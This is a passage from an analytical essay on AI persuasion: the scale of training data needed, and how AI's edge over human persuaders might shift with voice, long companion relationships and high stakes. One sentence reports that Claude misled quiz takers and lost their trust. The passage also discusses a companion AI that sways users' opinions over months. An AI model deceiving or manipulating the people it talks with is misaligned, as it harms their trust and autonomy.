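The number of conversations matters for training as well. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI. That is as many conversations as 3,000 professional canvassers have had in their careers so far, at the median of 10,000 each. The AI could learn from the measured result of every chat. The reward model in the 2025 study learned from about 0.2% as many conversations, so its small benefit to leading models is only weak evidence about what training on 30 million would achieve.

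### Voice, long relationships and high stakes

The comparison of AI with experts covers short text chats between strangers, so we have to guess how the AI's lead would change in other settings.

Speech would probably shrink the AI's lead over human debaters, because debaters talk much faster than they type, while an AI would have to slow down for the listener to follow. If the AI leads because it produces more words, humans and AI should be fairly close in speech. But this ignores the effects of tone of voice and quick reactions, and we don't know whether humans or AI would benefit more from those.

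The headroom argument is hardest to test for long relationships. Barnes's lower bound assumes lots of time with the target, and no persuader measured in these studies had nearly as much time as a spouse has. One of her benchmarks is a companion AI that, after some months, influences about half of its users' opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. In 2021, she gave a 30% chance that this would become possible well before AI could plan over long periods, and called her numbers "very made-up". Results from a 14-minute chat can't show whether her estimate was too low or too high.

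High stakes could favour either human or AI persuaders. People who might lose their savings have more reason to check claims, and an AI that makes many inaccurate claims may lose their trust, as Claude seemed to when quiz takers found out that it had misled them. People with a lot to lose may also want more information, which AI can supply faster than any human adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. So a 14-point change in what people say about a policy may not reliably predict how they would vote, invest or respond to a doctor's advice.
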